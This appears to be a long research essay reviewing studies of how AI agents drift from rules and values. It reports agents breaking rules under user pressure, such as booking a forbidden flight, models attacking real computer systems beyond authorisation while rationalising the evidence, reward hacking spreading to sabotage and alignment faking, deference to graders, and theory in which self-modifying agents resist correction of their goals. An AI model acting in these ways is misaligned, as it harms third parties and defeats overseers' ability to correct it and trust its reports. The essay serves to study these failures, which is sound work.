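An agent at an impasse could explain why it can't finish the task. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that has to get a user to Tokyo by nine in the morning under a rule against air travel. After several searches, it finds that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the user stresses the urgency, the agent books a flight "as an exception". In the same situation without the urgent language, it apologises and says that no permitted route exists. In this case, at least, the impasse alone didn't produce the violation.

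Across several simulated settings, GPT-4o passed 71.1% of rule checks under low pressure and 54.5% under high pressure. Its task success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0%, so breaking rules helped it complete tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed fewer checks under pressure, but its success rate fell.

Jiang and Tang also asked GPT-4o to review its plans for violations before acting, but it did slightly worse, falling 18.0 points instead of 16.6. Keeping signs of urgency and repeated failure away from the part of the system that made the plans worked better. This cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 22.4 points to 12.5, and GPT-4o's from 16.6 to 14.6. The rules were meant to hold however urgent the task was, so an agent that accepted them would not need to know the urgency to decide whether to follow them.

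In a later paper, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, put the idea into a simple model. Pressure *P* depends on how much work *W* remains, how many resources *r* are left to do it with, and a multiplier *M* for the user's urgency:

$$P = \sigma\!\left(\frac{W}{r}\cdot M\right), \qquad L(a) = P \cdot p_{\text{fail}}(a) + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \text{ breaks a rule}]$$

The agent picks the action *a* with the lowest loss *L*, which is the chance of failing at the task multiplied by the pressure *P*, plus a fixed penalty λ if the action breaks a rule. The function σ describes how sensitive a model is to pressure. If the agent is certain to fail by keeping the rule and certain to succeed by breaking it, the loss is *P* for keeping the rule and λ for breaking it. The agent therefore breaks the rule when *P* is greater than λ.

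Suppose σ changes nothing and λ is 4. An agent needs twelve more steps and has four left, so *W*/*r* is 3. With *M* at 1, the pressure is also 3, which is below λ, so the agent keeps the rule. If the user then becomes insistent and *M* rises to 1.5, the pressure becomes 4.5 and the agent breaks the rule, even though its values have not changed. Every agent of this kind will break the rule under enough pressure, so in a test that applies less than that, it will always keep the rule.

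Jiang and colleagues offer these equations as a way of thinking, not for calculating what real agents will do. The equations also don't settle whether the breaking point is part of the agent's values. A higher *M* shows what the agent will trade for success if the user's tone accurately conveys how bad failure would be, but it is an error of judgement if the tone changes and the stakes don't.

### Exceptions in an office

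An agent that breaks a rule under pressure may be judging well, because some rules should have exceptions. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) tested this with 1,200 short business scenarios. In one, a large customer will stay only if the company builds a special feature, but company policy forbids this. The person or model answering can follow the policy, make an exception or pass the decision to a superior. Some versions add a reason to make an exception: it would serve the company's goals, refusing would be risky, the customer was loyal in hard times, an executive has approved it, or it would earn the employee a bonus.

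When people had no added reason, they followed the policy 71.8% of the time and made an exception 10.9% of the time. When they had one, they followed the policy only 42.0% to 52.0% of the time, depending on the reason. They made exceptions most often, 33.4% of the time, when someone in authority backed the idea.

Much of this probably reflects ordinary judgement. A sensible employee would take into account that an executive has accepted responsibility for an exception. Even without pressure, people's choices in the same scenario agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. An exception may serve the company's goal better than the policy does, so it isn't always a deviation.

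The bonus is a clearer case, because it has no bearing on what is best for the company. It nearly doubled how often people made exceptions, to 20.1%. Some may have knowingly put their own interests first, and others may have convinced themselves that the customer deserved special treatment, but we can't tell which from their choices alone. The participants were also paid volunteers imagining a job, and someone with a real bonus at stake might act differently.

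GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss made an exception for the bonus only 0.6% to 4.0% of the time. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that training discourages models from serving themselves. That is plausible, but a language model has no obvious use for a bonus, so turning one down is weak evidence that it can resist temptation. In experiments by Sehwag and colleagues, models broke rules more often when they were offered more influence or threatened with replacement.

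In the office test, the imaginary employee can hand the problem to someone else. GPT-5 did so in 31.3% of the scenarios without pressure and in 54% to 72% of those with it. Models in the tool experiments could give up, but they only got a sterner message in reply. The office test also asks for just one decision, while an agent at work makes many in a row and can see its earlier decisions as it goes.

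### Drifting away from a goal

Such a record can cause goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this by putting language models in charge of a fictional investment fund. The standing instructions gave the model one goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund as low as possible. Each quarter, the model bought and sold stocks and had to choose between low emissions and high profits. It also received client emails and news stories about rival funds that favored the other goal, but none contained an instruction to change goals.

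To measure drift, the researchers look at the share φ of the available budget that the model invests in stocks that suit its goal. They compare a baseline run without pressure (φ_b) with a test run (φ_e):

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

A model that invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test has a drift score of 0.2. A separate score covers stocks that the model should have sold but kept.

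When the instructions only stated the goal, models told to pursue profit drifted much more (scores from 0.51 to 0.93) than models told to reduce emissions (0.25 to 0.37). The models may prefer low emissions and have used the emails as an excuse to act on that preference. The difference may also come from the emails and articles, which were not the same in the two versions. Arike and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. They noticed that messages had the most effect when they appealed to the model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest, which looks like a learned value competing with an assigned goal. For example, an email about helping pensioners had more effect than a blunt demand.

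An emphatic instruction to pursue the goal and ignore everything else greatly reduced drift under this kind of pressure. It was less effective when the researchers told models to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, though in the hardest versions it kept a small portion of its old ones.

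A model that has been pursuing profit for a while may keep doing so because its instructions are too far back in the record. The researchers tested this by replacing the whole profit-seeking phase with a meaningless message of the same length. The models drifted much less, which suggests that distance is not the main cause. The researchers then kept the messages to the model but replaced its past replies with nonsense, and drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. A model seems to continue a pattern it sees repeated in its own replies, even when the replies mean nothing. Most statistical tests of this explanation were not significant, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the explanation is right, this kind of drift is a distortion, because nonsense gives a model no reason to care less about emissions.

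Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. They measured the money that a model holds in the right stocks (*S*) and in the wrong ones (*M*) as parts of its total budget *T*:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{S - M}{T}\right)$$

If the model has invested everything, the score equals *M*/*T*, the share of its money in the wrong stocks. It returns to zero if the model corrects itself. The newer models had the goal of profit, an explicit instruction to use the whole budget for it, and a stream of messages about the environment. Apart from minor fluctuations, they showed no drift over 30 steps.

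But the newer models did much worse when they took over from a weaker one. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted. The researchers then gave its record to the newer models and asked them to continue. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued drifting. When they reasoned before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the correct goal but still had trouble following it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered.

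This resembles Gemma 2's knowing-doing gap in the button game. In one of the longer versions, the models spent each quarter's new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks that GPT-4o-mini had left them. Misunderstanding could explain some of this. GPT-5-mini also had trouble when the instructions didn't say that the budget included existing stocks, and it recovered once they did. Apart from GPT-5.1, the other models still fell short with the clearer instructions.

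A model's own past actions can have the same effect. The researchers had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the standing instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. With reasoning, Claude usually switched to the new goal. An agent that had come to value profit would have little reason to switch after thinking briefly, so this too looks like distortion.

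The effect depends heavily on the task. Menon and colleagues also had models manage the queue in an imaginary hospital emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The pressure came from patients dying and from messages urging the models to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept fairly close to the assigned order, even though their own values might be expected to favor the sickest too. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. The models may have recovered more easily because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Never drifting also has a drawback, because the agent will follow a bad instruction as faithfully as a good one.

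These experiments are small, with ten runs per condition for the fund and five for the hospital. The fund test in which a model takes over under pressure used only one of GPT-4o-mini's records. The experiments still show that a model that keeps to its goal perfectly when it starts a task from the beginning may lose that goal when it joins halfway through.

### Explaining away the evidence

Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In July 2026, Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September after a longer investigation, saying it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

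In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet early in a long run. It spent most of the run trying to publish harmful software there and eventually succeeded. It treated what it found as parts of an elaborate simulation. For instance, when real security companies examined its software, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also stopped the record at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged this in up to about 88% of its answers. About 180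 actions later, the figure had fallen to about 15%, although the evidence had grown stronger.

To test whether the model was misjudging the evidence or caring too little about harm, Anthropic edited the record to include unmistakable evidence. When Anthropic added a line saying that the target was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, but in 22% of these runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model therefore seems to care whether its targets are real, and its failure to see that they were real was partly an error of judgement.

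Strong but incomplete evidence, presented just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of runs in which it noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. A careful agent would stop to check if there were a serious chance of harming strangers, though this one stopped reliably only when the evidence left no room for doubt. The situation seems to have revealed an existing disposition to take risks with other people's systems. Anthropic likewise found two faults, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness.

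The model's own record also strongly influenced what it did, as in the investment fund. Anthropic inserted a reminder that the model should touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, 55% of the time when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and only 40% of the time after three turns. The reminder was still in its record, but a few turns of carrying on were enough to weaken its effect.

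It is less clear whether the model's mistake was sincere. When Anthropic described a question as private, the model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, but confusion alone doesn't explain why it adjusted its stated beliefs to suit what it was already doing.

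Other Claude models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission because the company had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that it had acted on a false belief, though it was careless not to check. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy. Later it realised its mistake and stopped. But when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by luck.

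Baker's argument depends on errors that training has fitted to the score, and the incidents offer little support for the existence of such errors. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training did not directly reward the bias. The bias could be a leftover that caused harm only when the evidence about what was real was mixed. Mythos 5's values also did not change in any lasting way during the incident. The copies that read the evidence correctly had the same weights and differed only in lacking the record of what the model had already done.

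## How repeated deviations can change an agent's values

A deviation may leave little behind, as the copies of Mythos 5 that read the evidence correctly show. Once the task is over and its record is gone, nothing remains of the mistake. A deviation can affect an agent's values only if it changes something that outlasts the task, such as the agent's weights, the data for later training, a memory the agent carries between jobs, or the surroundings it works in.

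David Udell, who has written about shard theory, illustrates the worry with what he calls the law school problem. Someone goes to law school to do good, and the profession's daily incentives change their aims without anyone arguing them out of their ideals. They might win praise for good grades and offers from large firms, come to enjoy winning, make friends who want the same offers, and buy a house that only a large salary can pay for. Ten years later, they could afford to work for a legal aid office, but the idea bores them.

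The same career has other possible explanations. The lawyer may still want to do good but need the salary to pay the mortgage. If so, they would move to the legal aid office once it was paid off. Or they may have concluded that they help more people by donating part of a large salary, which is a new plan for the same values. Only the bored lawyer's values have drifted. When an AI system's behaviour changes, these other explanations also need to be checked before concluding that its values have drifted.

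### How reward strengthens a deviation

Training can strengthen a deviation even when the agent could have done something that served the training objective better, because training can compare only the things the agent actually tries. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training language models, a model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three attempts at a programming task fail and score 0, while a fourth makes a sloppy repair and scores 0.6. The sloppy repair has an advantage of +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore makes sloppy repairs more likely, even though a proper repair would have scored 1.

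Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a behaviour spreads under this method, with an equation inspired by population genetics. Let *f* be the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and let *g* be how many standard deviations better it scores than the alternatives. Advantages average zero, so the behaviour has a mean advantage of *g*(1 − *f*) and the alternatives have −*gf*. Training pushes each in proportion to its mean advantage and to how often it occurs. The behaviour therefore gains exactly as much weight as the alternatives lose, and its log-odds *L* = ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) change at the rate

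$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,f(1-f)$$

where *c* is a constant that depends on the training method. Behaviours with a positive *g* spread, those with a negative *g* shrink, and those with a *g* near zero stay as common as they were. That last case covers the leftover biases that neither help nor hurt the score.

The factor *f*(1 − *f*) makes rare behaviours slow to spread. If *g* stays constant, solving the equation gives these times:

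| Share of attempts at the start | Time to reach half of all attempts, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 76 |

A deviation that occurs once in a thousand attempts may therefore still be rare when training ends, even if it scores well every time, but one that is already habitual can quickly become dominant.

Reflection AI set the constant using a single training run. A companion equation for the reward then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler prediction, based on the best score the model could reach in several tries, had a correlation of 0.46. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. But the company's examples are rigid templates and unnecessary formatting,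 which are habits of style rather than values.

Rewarded habits can also spread to situations where nobody wanted them, although picking up a habit is a much smaller change than gaining a new value. The company trained its model on tasks, such as customer service, that sometimes required asking the user for missing information. The model then began to ask needless questions in ordinary conversations, and extra penalties later reduced the habit.

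### From cheating to wider misconduct

Whether reward changes an agent's motives may depend on why the agent acted. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), a LessWrong post, suggests thinking of a model as having several motives that it may act on in a given kind of task. When an action scores well, the model gets better at it, and the motive behind it grows stronger at the expense of the others. Both effects carry over to other tasks, depending on how similar those tasks are. On this view, if one law student wins a distasteful case out of duty to the client and another wins it for the thrill of winning, the first student's sense of duty would grow stronger, while the second would become more motivated by the thrill.

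The best-known evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who studied a model that learned *reward hacking* in real coding environments, which means it earned reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. As Jerry Kaplan recounts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the model went on to misbehave in six evaluations, including ones for sabotage and pretending to be aligned. Cheating on a coding test doesn't require sabotage elsewhere, so training seems to have changed something more general than a coding habit.

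MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested a simple remedy called *inoculation prompting*. During training, the developers tell the model that the shortcut is permitted. The model still learns to take the shortcut, but it misbehaves less in other ways.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains this in terms of the many kinds of characters a language model learns to imitate from text. Later training selects among them. A character who cheats against the rules is probably bad in other ways, but one who cheats on request may just be doing as asked.

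Puria's account suggests another explanation. Suppose a model with a rule-following motive scores 0.5 on a task, while one with a rule-breaking motive scores 1 by cheating. Training will favour the rule-breaking motive. If the instructions permit cheating, the model with the rule-following motive can also cheat and score 1, so training no longer favours the rule-breaking motive.

A related experiment fits the explanation about character better. Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of insecure computer code, and it began to give alarming answers to unrelated questions, saying for instance that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the examples presented it as educational. The model was trained to imitate fixed examples, so training could not favor one motive over another for scoring higher. The two sets of examples differed in what they implied about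 whoever would write such code.

Misconduct doesn't always spread, and when it does, the effect can be small. Kaplan cites a study by Dickson in which nine open models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without that training. The effect also depends on the topic of the training data. Insecure code had relatively little effect on the Qwen 2.5 models, but bad medical advice made one of them misaligned. Giving a model permission to misbehave during training, as inoculation prompting does, is only a partial remedy. Højmark and colleagues point to later work in which models trained this way still generalised badly.

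What an agent learns from training may also depend on which features stand out to it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in over 100 sequences and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents generalised. If this holds for language models, a prominent notice that cheating is allowed could change what a model learns even if the reward stays the same.

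Misconduct can also be hard to notice and remove. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as overstating their confidence or altering an exposed score. In some cases, ordinary performance held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove.

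### Learning to follow the grader

Some o3 snapshots broke promises when they believed the grader rewarded it, which suggests a more specific change of motive. Højmark and colleagues gave the snapshots these beliefs by training them further on invented documents about what the grader rewarded and what another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leaders, wanted. They didn't put the grading criteria in the prompt, because a model might recognise a test and do whatever it thought the testers hoped to see.

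Some of the invented preferences were trivial, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described two authorities, neither of them a grader, the models' leanings changed comparatively little over training. So training seems to have made the models defer specifically to graders rather than to authorities in general.

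The late snapshot broke its promises about as often before it had seen any documents as it did after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task. Only the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour much. The snapshot behaved as if it had already assumed that graders reward finishing the task.

The link between particular misdeeds and a general motive is clearest in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers compared the original model with a version trained in reward hacking. When they changed what the models believed about the grader, the original's behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the reward-hacking version's shifted by 86. Besides learning a set of tricks, the reward-hacking version had become much more responsive to whatever it thought would score well.

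This is a lasting change in what guides the model's actions, but it may not be a change in what the model values for its own sake. A model could follow the grader because it values approval itself or because approval protects some other goal, and the experiment treats both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect models to value reward itself. A model that seeks reward as a means to a distant goal needs an extra reasoning step to check whether reward still serves that goal. If reward always serves the goal during training, the check never changes what the model does and may disappear. The model would then seek reward for its own sake, like a lawyer who first wanted a promotion in order to do good and now just wants promotions.

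More training may not undo the change. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model with the goals its developers intended and a model that seeks a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. If developers penalise a misdeed, the score-seeking model may learn only that this grader scores that misdeed poorly.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to say why the results differ. The result is still a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

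Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a framework for studying such differences, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It lets researchers measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which they have mostly debated without numbers. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

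Training on a wider variety of tasks could favour general motives over narrow tricks. Suppose training lasts 10,000 steps, divided equally among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind gets 1,000 steps of reinforcement. With 100 kinds, it gets only 100. A motive that helps with every task gets 10,000 steps in both cases. The difference matters more because rare behaviours grow slowly, so training may end before a narrow trick becomes common. This assumes that what the motive gains on one task carries over fully to the others. If nothing carried over, the motive would have to grow separately in each kind of task and would lose its advantage.

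Developers could use varied training to expose offsetting errors, but that training may also strengthen a motive that leads the agent to score well throughout training and behave differently when nobody is grading.

### What passes through training data

A deviation can also last without earning any reward. If a developer discards a model's bad answers and trains the next version, or a different model, on the rest, that model learns to imitate the remaining answers, including any deviations in them. Reflection AI often trained its models on the outputs of their earlier versions. For one set of tasks involving software tools, it kept only attempts that earned full reward and used automatic graders to check for shortcuts and other faults.

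Filters like these catch what a grader can see in an answer. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments suggesting that a model can pass on its intentions to a student model even when researchers remove every example of the first model acting on them. In another case, a student came to like something its teacher liked, even though another model that knew what to look for had filtered the data. Similarly, a law firm might teach new lawyers to think like colleagues who acted unethically, even if it never mentions what those colleagues did.

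Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how different phases of training affect the opinions that language models express. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, first with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then with preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. They collected five answers to each question and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

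For each topic *T* and stance *s*, the value *v*(*T*)*ₛ* is the average probability that GPT-4o assigned to that stance. The drift between an earlier time *t* and a later time *t′* is the difference:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

Most of the change came early in the first phase. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its neutral answers about immigration rose by 0.38, and it was close to its most neutral after 9% of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, its neutral answers rose by only 0.01 and its supportive ones by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made the models more neutral because the chatbot in those conversations was GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If they are right, the models developed an apparent opinion by learning from GPT-3.5's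 caution, in data that developers may have chosen for other reasons.

Preference optimisation usually changed the models' stances less. With a method called DPO, no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change moved by more than 0.13, though another method, SimPO, raised supportive answers about climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues argue that the changes were generally small because the better and worse answers in common datasets express nearly the same values. In the equation for spreading behaviours, this means *g* is close to zero. When they built a dataset in which the two answers expressed clearly different values, preference optimisation did move the models' stances.

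So values that form in the first phase persist if later training neither rewards nor penalizes them, but they can change if it does. The o3 snapshots went through training that favoured doing what the grader would reward, and their behaviour kept changing.

### Change without training

Earlier tasks can still affect an agent with fixed weights if it keeps a memory. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built simulated societies to see whether this changes the values agents express. They created about 1,200 characters based on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each character had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression. Language models played the characters in about 4,000 conversations about topics such as retirement ages and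 automation in shops.

After each conversation, the agent saved a summary of the discussion, any change in its stance and the likely effects on its values. It read these summaries before its next conversation, so small changes could add up, but only 2% to 7% of the characters drifted substantially.

More than half of the characters failed to express their assigned values from the start, a much larger share than drifted. This makes the low rate of drift less reassuring, since a character that never held its assigned values can't lose them. There were also few conversations, averaging no more than about seven per character. And because the values were roles that the researchers had assigned, the results don't show whether an agent's own values would change.

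Feedback from the world can have a stronger effect than conversation. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, shows that such feedback can make an agent optimise for something without any training, with harmful side effects. This is called *in-context reward hacking*. For example, an agent that writes posts for a company might see which ones attract the most replies and use those as models for the next batch. Because angry posts attract replies, each batch would be a little angrier than the last. Repeated posting and selection would change the agent's behaviour as training would, although its weights stay the same and nobody chose anger as a goal.

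If someone deletes the record of past posts, the agent will go back to writing as it did at first. But its readership may not return to what it was, and readers can affect later training. Suppose the invented coding assistant from earlier has 100 regular users, half of whom want fast code and half careful code. It stops checking once the tests pass, so a fifth of the remaining careful users leave each month. After six months, about 13 of them are left, along with the 50 who want speed. If the developers then train the assistant on its users' ratings, 79% of the ratings will come from people who like it to stop early. The original habit came from a bias about passing tests, but the new training could teach the assistant to prefer speed.

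A lawyer's surroundings can work in the same way. Each compromise attracts clients and colleagues who approve of such compromises and drives away those who don't. Eventually, nearly everyone whose approval the lawyer wants approves of them, even if no single case changed the lawyer's mind.

### Opinions and actions

Safety training can change what a language model says more than what it does. After Anthropic's model had learned to cheat, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave it further safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats. The model then looked aligned in chat evaluations but continued to misbehave in tasks where it acted as an agent.

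Both *Value Drifts* and the work on simulated societies measure what models say in conversation. A model that becomes more neutral about immigration may have learned only a polite way to answer. Researchers could test whether anything that guides its actions has changed by asking it to draft a law or divide a budget, without asking for its opinion. The gpt-oss-120b experiment is better evidence of such a change, because it measured what the models did when two parties wanted different things.

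In MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, between 40% and 80% of the model's misaligned responses combined misaligned reasoning with an acceptable final answer. Anyone who read only the final answers would have missed the misalignment in those responses.

Kaplan found that reasoning can also hide a change without looking suspicious. He gave two small open models further training on medical advice. Some versions saw only good advice, some saw only advice that was harmful in subtle ways, and the rest saw a mixture. As the harmful share rose, Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason before answering, became steadily more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests. Qwen3.5-9B, which does reason, behaved like a model trained on good advice until 90% of the advice was harmful. But its internal activity shifted steadily, as Llama's did. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning, its answers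 shifted steadily too.

Reasoning may hide the shift partly because the model reconsiders its changed inclinations, much as a person feels an urge and thinks better of it. Filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much of the shift as real reasoning did, though this estimate is less certain. If so, reconsideration can't be the whole explanation. Either way, the same weights produce different conduct depending on the reasoning setting, which businesses often turn down to save money.

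### Detecting a small change

Each deviation may change an agent only slightly, so researchers need to measure small changes. Kaplan gives the example of a model whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Models answer differently each time, so some of this increase could be chance. Even with a perfect judge and independent answers, researchers would need about 2,000 answers from each version of the model for a gap of that size to just exceed the usual margin of error.

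His own method is based on how laboratories check their scales. He first compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. He then measures models he has deliberately changed by known amounts. He wrote 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about accepting human oversight, and worded each question in six ways. Answers to the six versions of a question tend to agree, so he counts them as one piece of evidence. This way, he could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

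An overall score that averages many values could miss a large change in one of them. In a preliminary test of seven traits, self-interest and acceptance of oversight changed most clearly, while the combined score did not change.

A released model can change while keeping the same name. Kaplan cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Like other researchers whose studies of released models Kaplan reviews, Kirgis and colleagues don't report the smallest change they could have detected. Kaplan's method provides that figure, but his questions are all in chat form, so Anthropic's cheating model might have passed them after its extra safety training.

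## How small errors grow when agents modify themselves or build successors

Developers still decide when to retrain a model, even if they can't always measure what the retraining changed. They may soon share that decision with the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, although people still chose most of the goals. The company warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors. It also thinks models might prove aligned and capable enough to solve alignment problems that people haven't.

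An agent that can rewrite itself or design its successor has some control over the next version's values. This could make its values more stable, because an agent that has a goal has a reason to make sure its successors share it.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost any sufficiently capable AI system will try to protect its utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. In a talk on the same subject, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, its future self would work against everything it now wants, so it will try to prevent the change. The agent only has to predict that its later actions will follow its later goals; it doesn't have to be attached to its goals as such.

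Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have an odd utility function that refers to itself, such as one satisfied only when the stored function reads zero. It might delete part of its utility function to save storage, if it expects never to need that part. Or it might make itself value revenge, because enemies who know this will leave it alone. He considers the first two unlikely, but the second resembles something that could happen to an agent with many values. If it drops a value that seems irrelevant but turns out to matter, it may no longer care enough to restore it.

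*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned the argument into a theorem. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step, which can be almost any policy. It earns a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and discounts future utility by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay.

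"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to come from | What it does |
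|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either policy | Types the command, because everything will then count as perfect |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy, whatever it changes | Doesn't care either way, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it is about to adopt | Leaves the command alone, because its future self would stop trying to win |

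The realistic agent values an action *a* together with a next policy π′ at

$$Q(a, \pi') = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_1 + \gamma V_1^{\pi'}\,]$$

Here *u*₁ is the utility the agent gets now, and V₁ is the discounted utility it expects once π′ takes over. The subscript 1 means that both are calculated with the agent's original utility function.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version of it will choose perfectly too, as judged by the original utility function. Adopting a policy that would act badly after some possible observation would lower V₁. The agent could do better by keeping its present policy, so a perfect chooser would not make the change. The same reasoning applies at each later step. An earlier result, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), covered agents that modify themselves only for a definite gain. The newer theorem also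 covers agents that modify themselves when it makes no difference, and shows that any changes they make are harmless.

Under the theorem, the agent preserves whatever goal it starts with, even a wrong one. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent will resist if its designers try to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers intended the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what they want, the agent may turn itself into one that no longer learns. The theorem also doesn't rule out that the chess player will keep its goals but hack the chess program to report a win.

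The theorem doesn't apply to Baker's imagined AI for two reasons. The AI has many values that are active at different times, so it has no single utility function to protect. It also has biases, so it doesn't choose perfectly.

### What a small tolerance allows

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that an agent can choose almost perfectly and still fail to keep its goals almost perfectly. The paper uses the same model as Everitt and colleagues and studies four imperfect agents, with ε measuring the size of the imperfection in each.

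- An *ε-optimiser* has the right utility function but may settle for a plan worth up to ε less than the best one.
- An *ε-misaligned* agent chooses perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- An *ε-ignorant* agent chooses perfectly, but the probabilities it gives to what it will observe next are wrong by up to ε.
- An *ε-impatient* agent chooses perfectly, but its discount factor is too low, so it cares too little about the future.

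Only the ε-optimiser can get worse over time. Suppose that at step *t* it will have turned into something that loses *d* of the value still available from then on. Seen from the start, a loss that far away counts for only γ^(*t*−1) times *d*. The agent accepts any plan that costs it no more than ε, so it may accept this one if

$$\gamma^{t-1} d \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad d \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}$$

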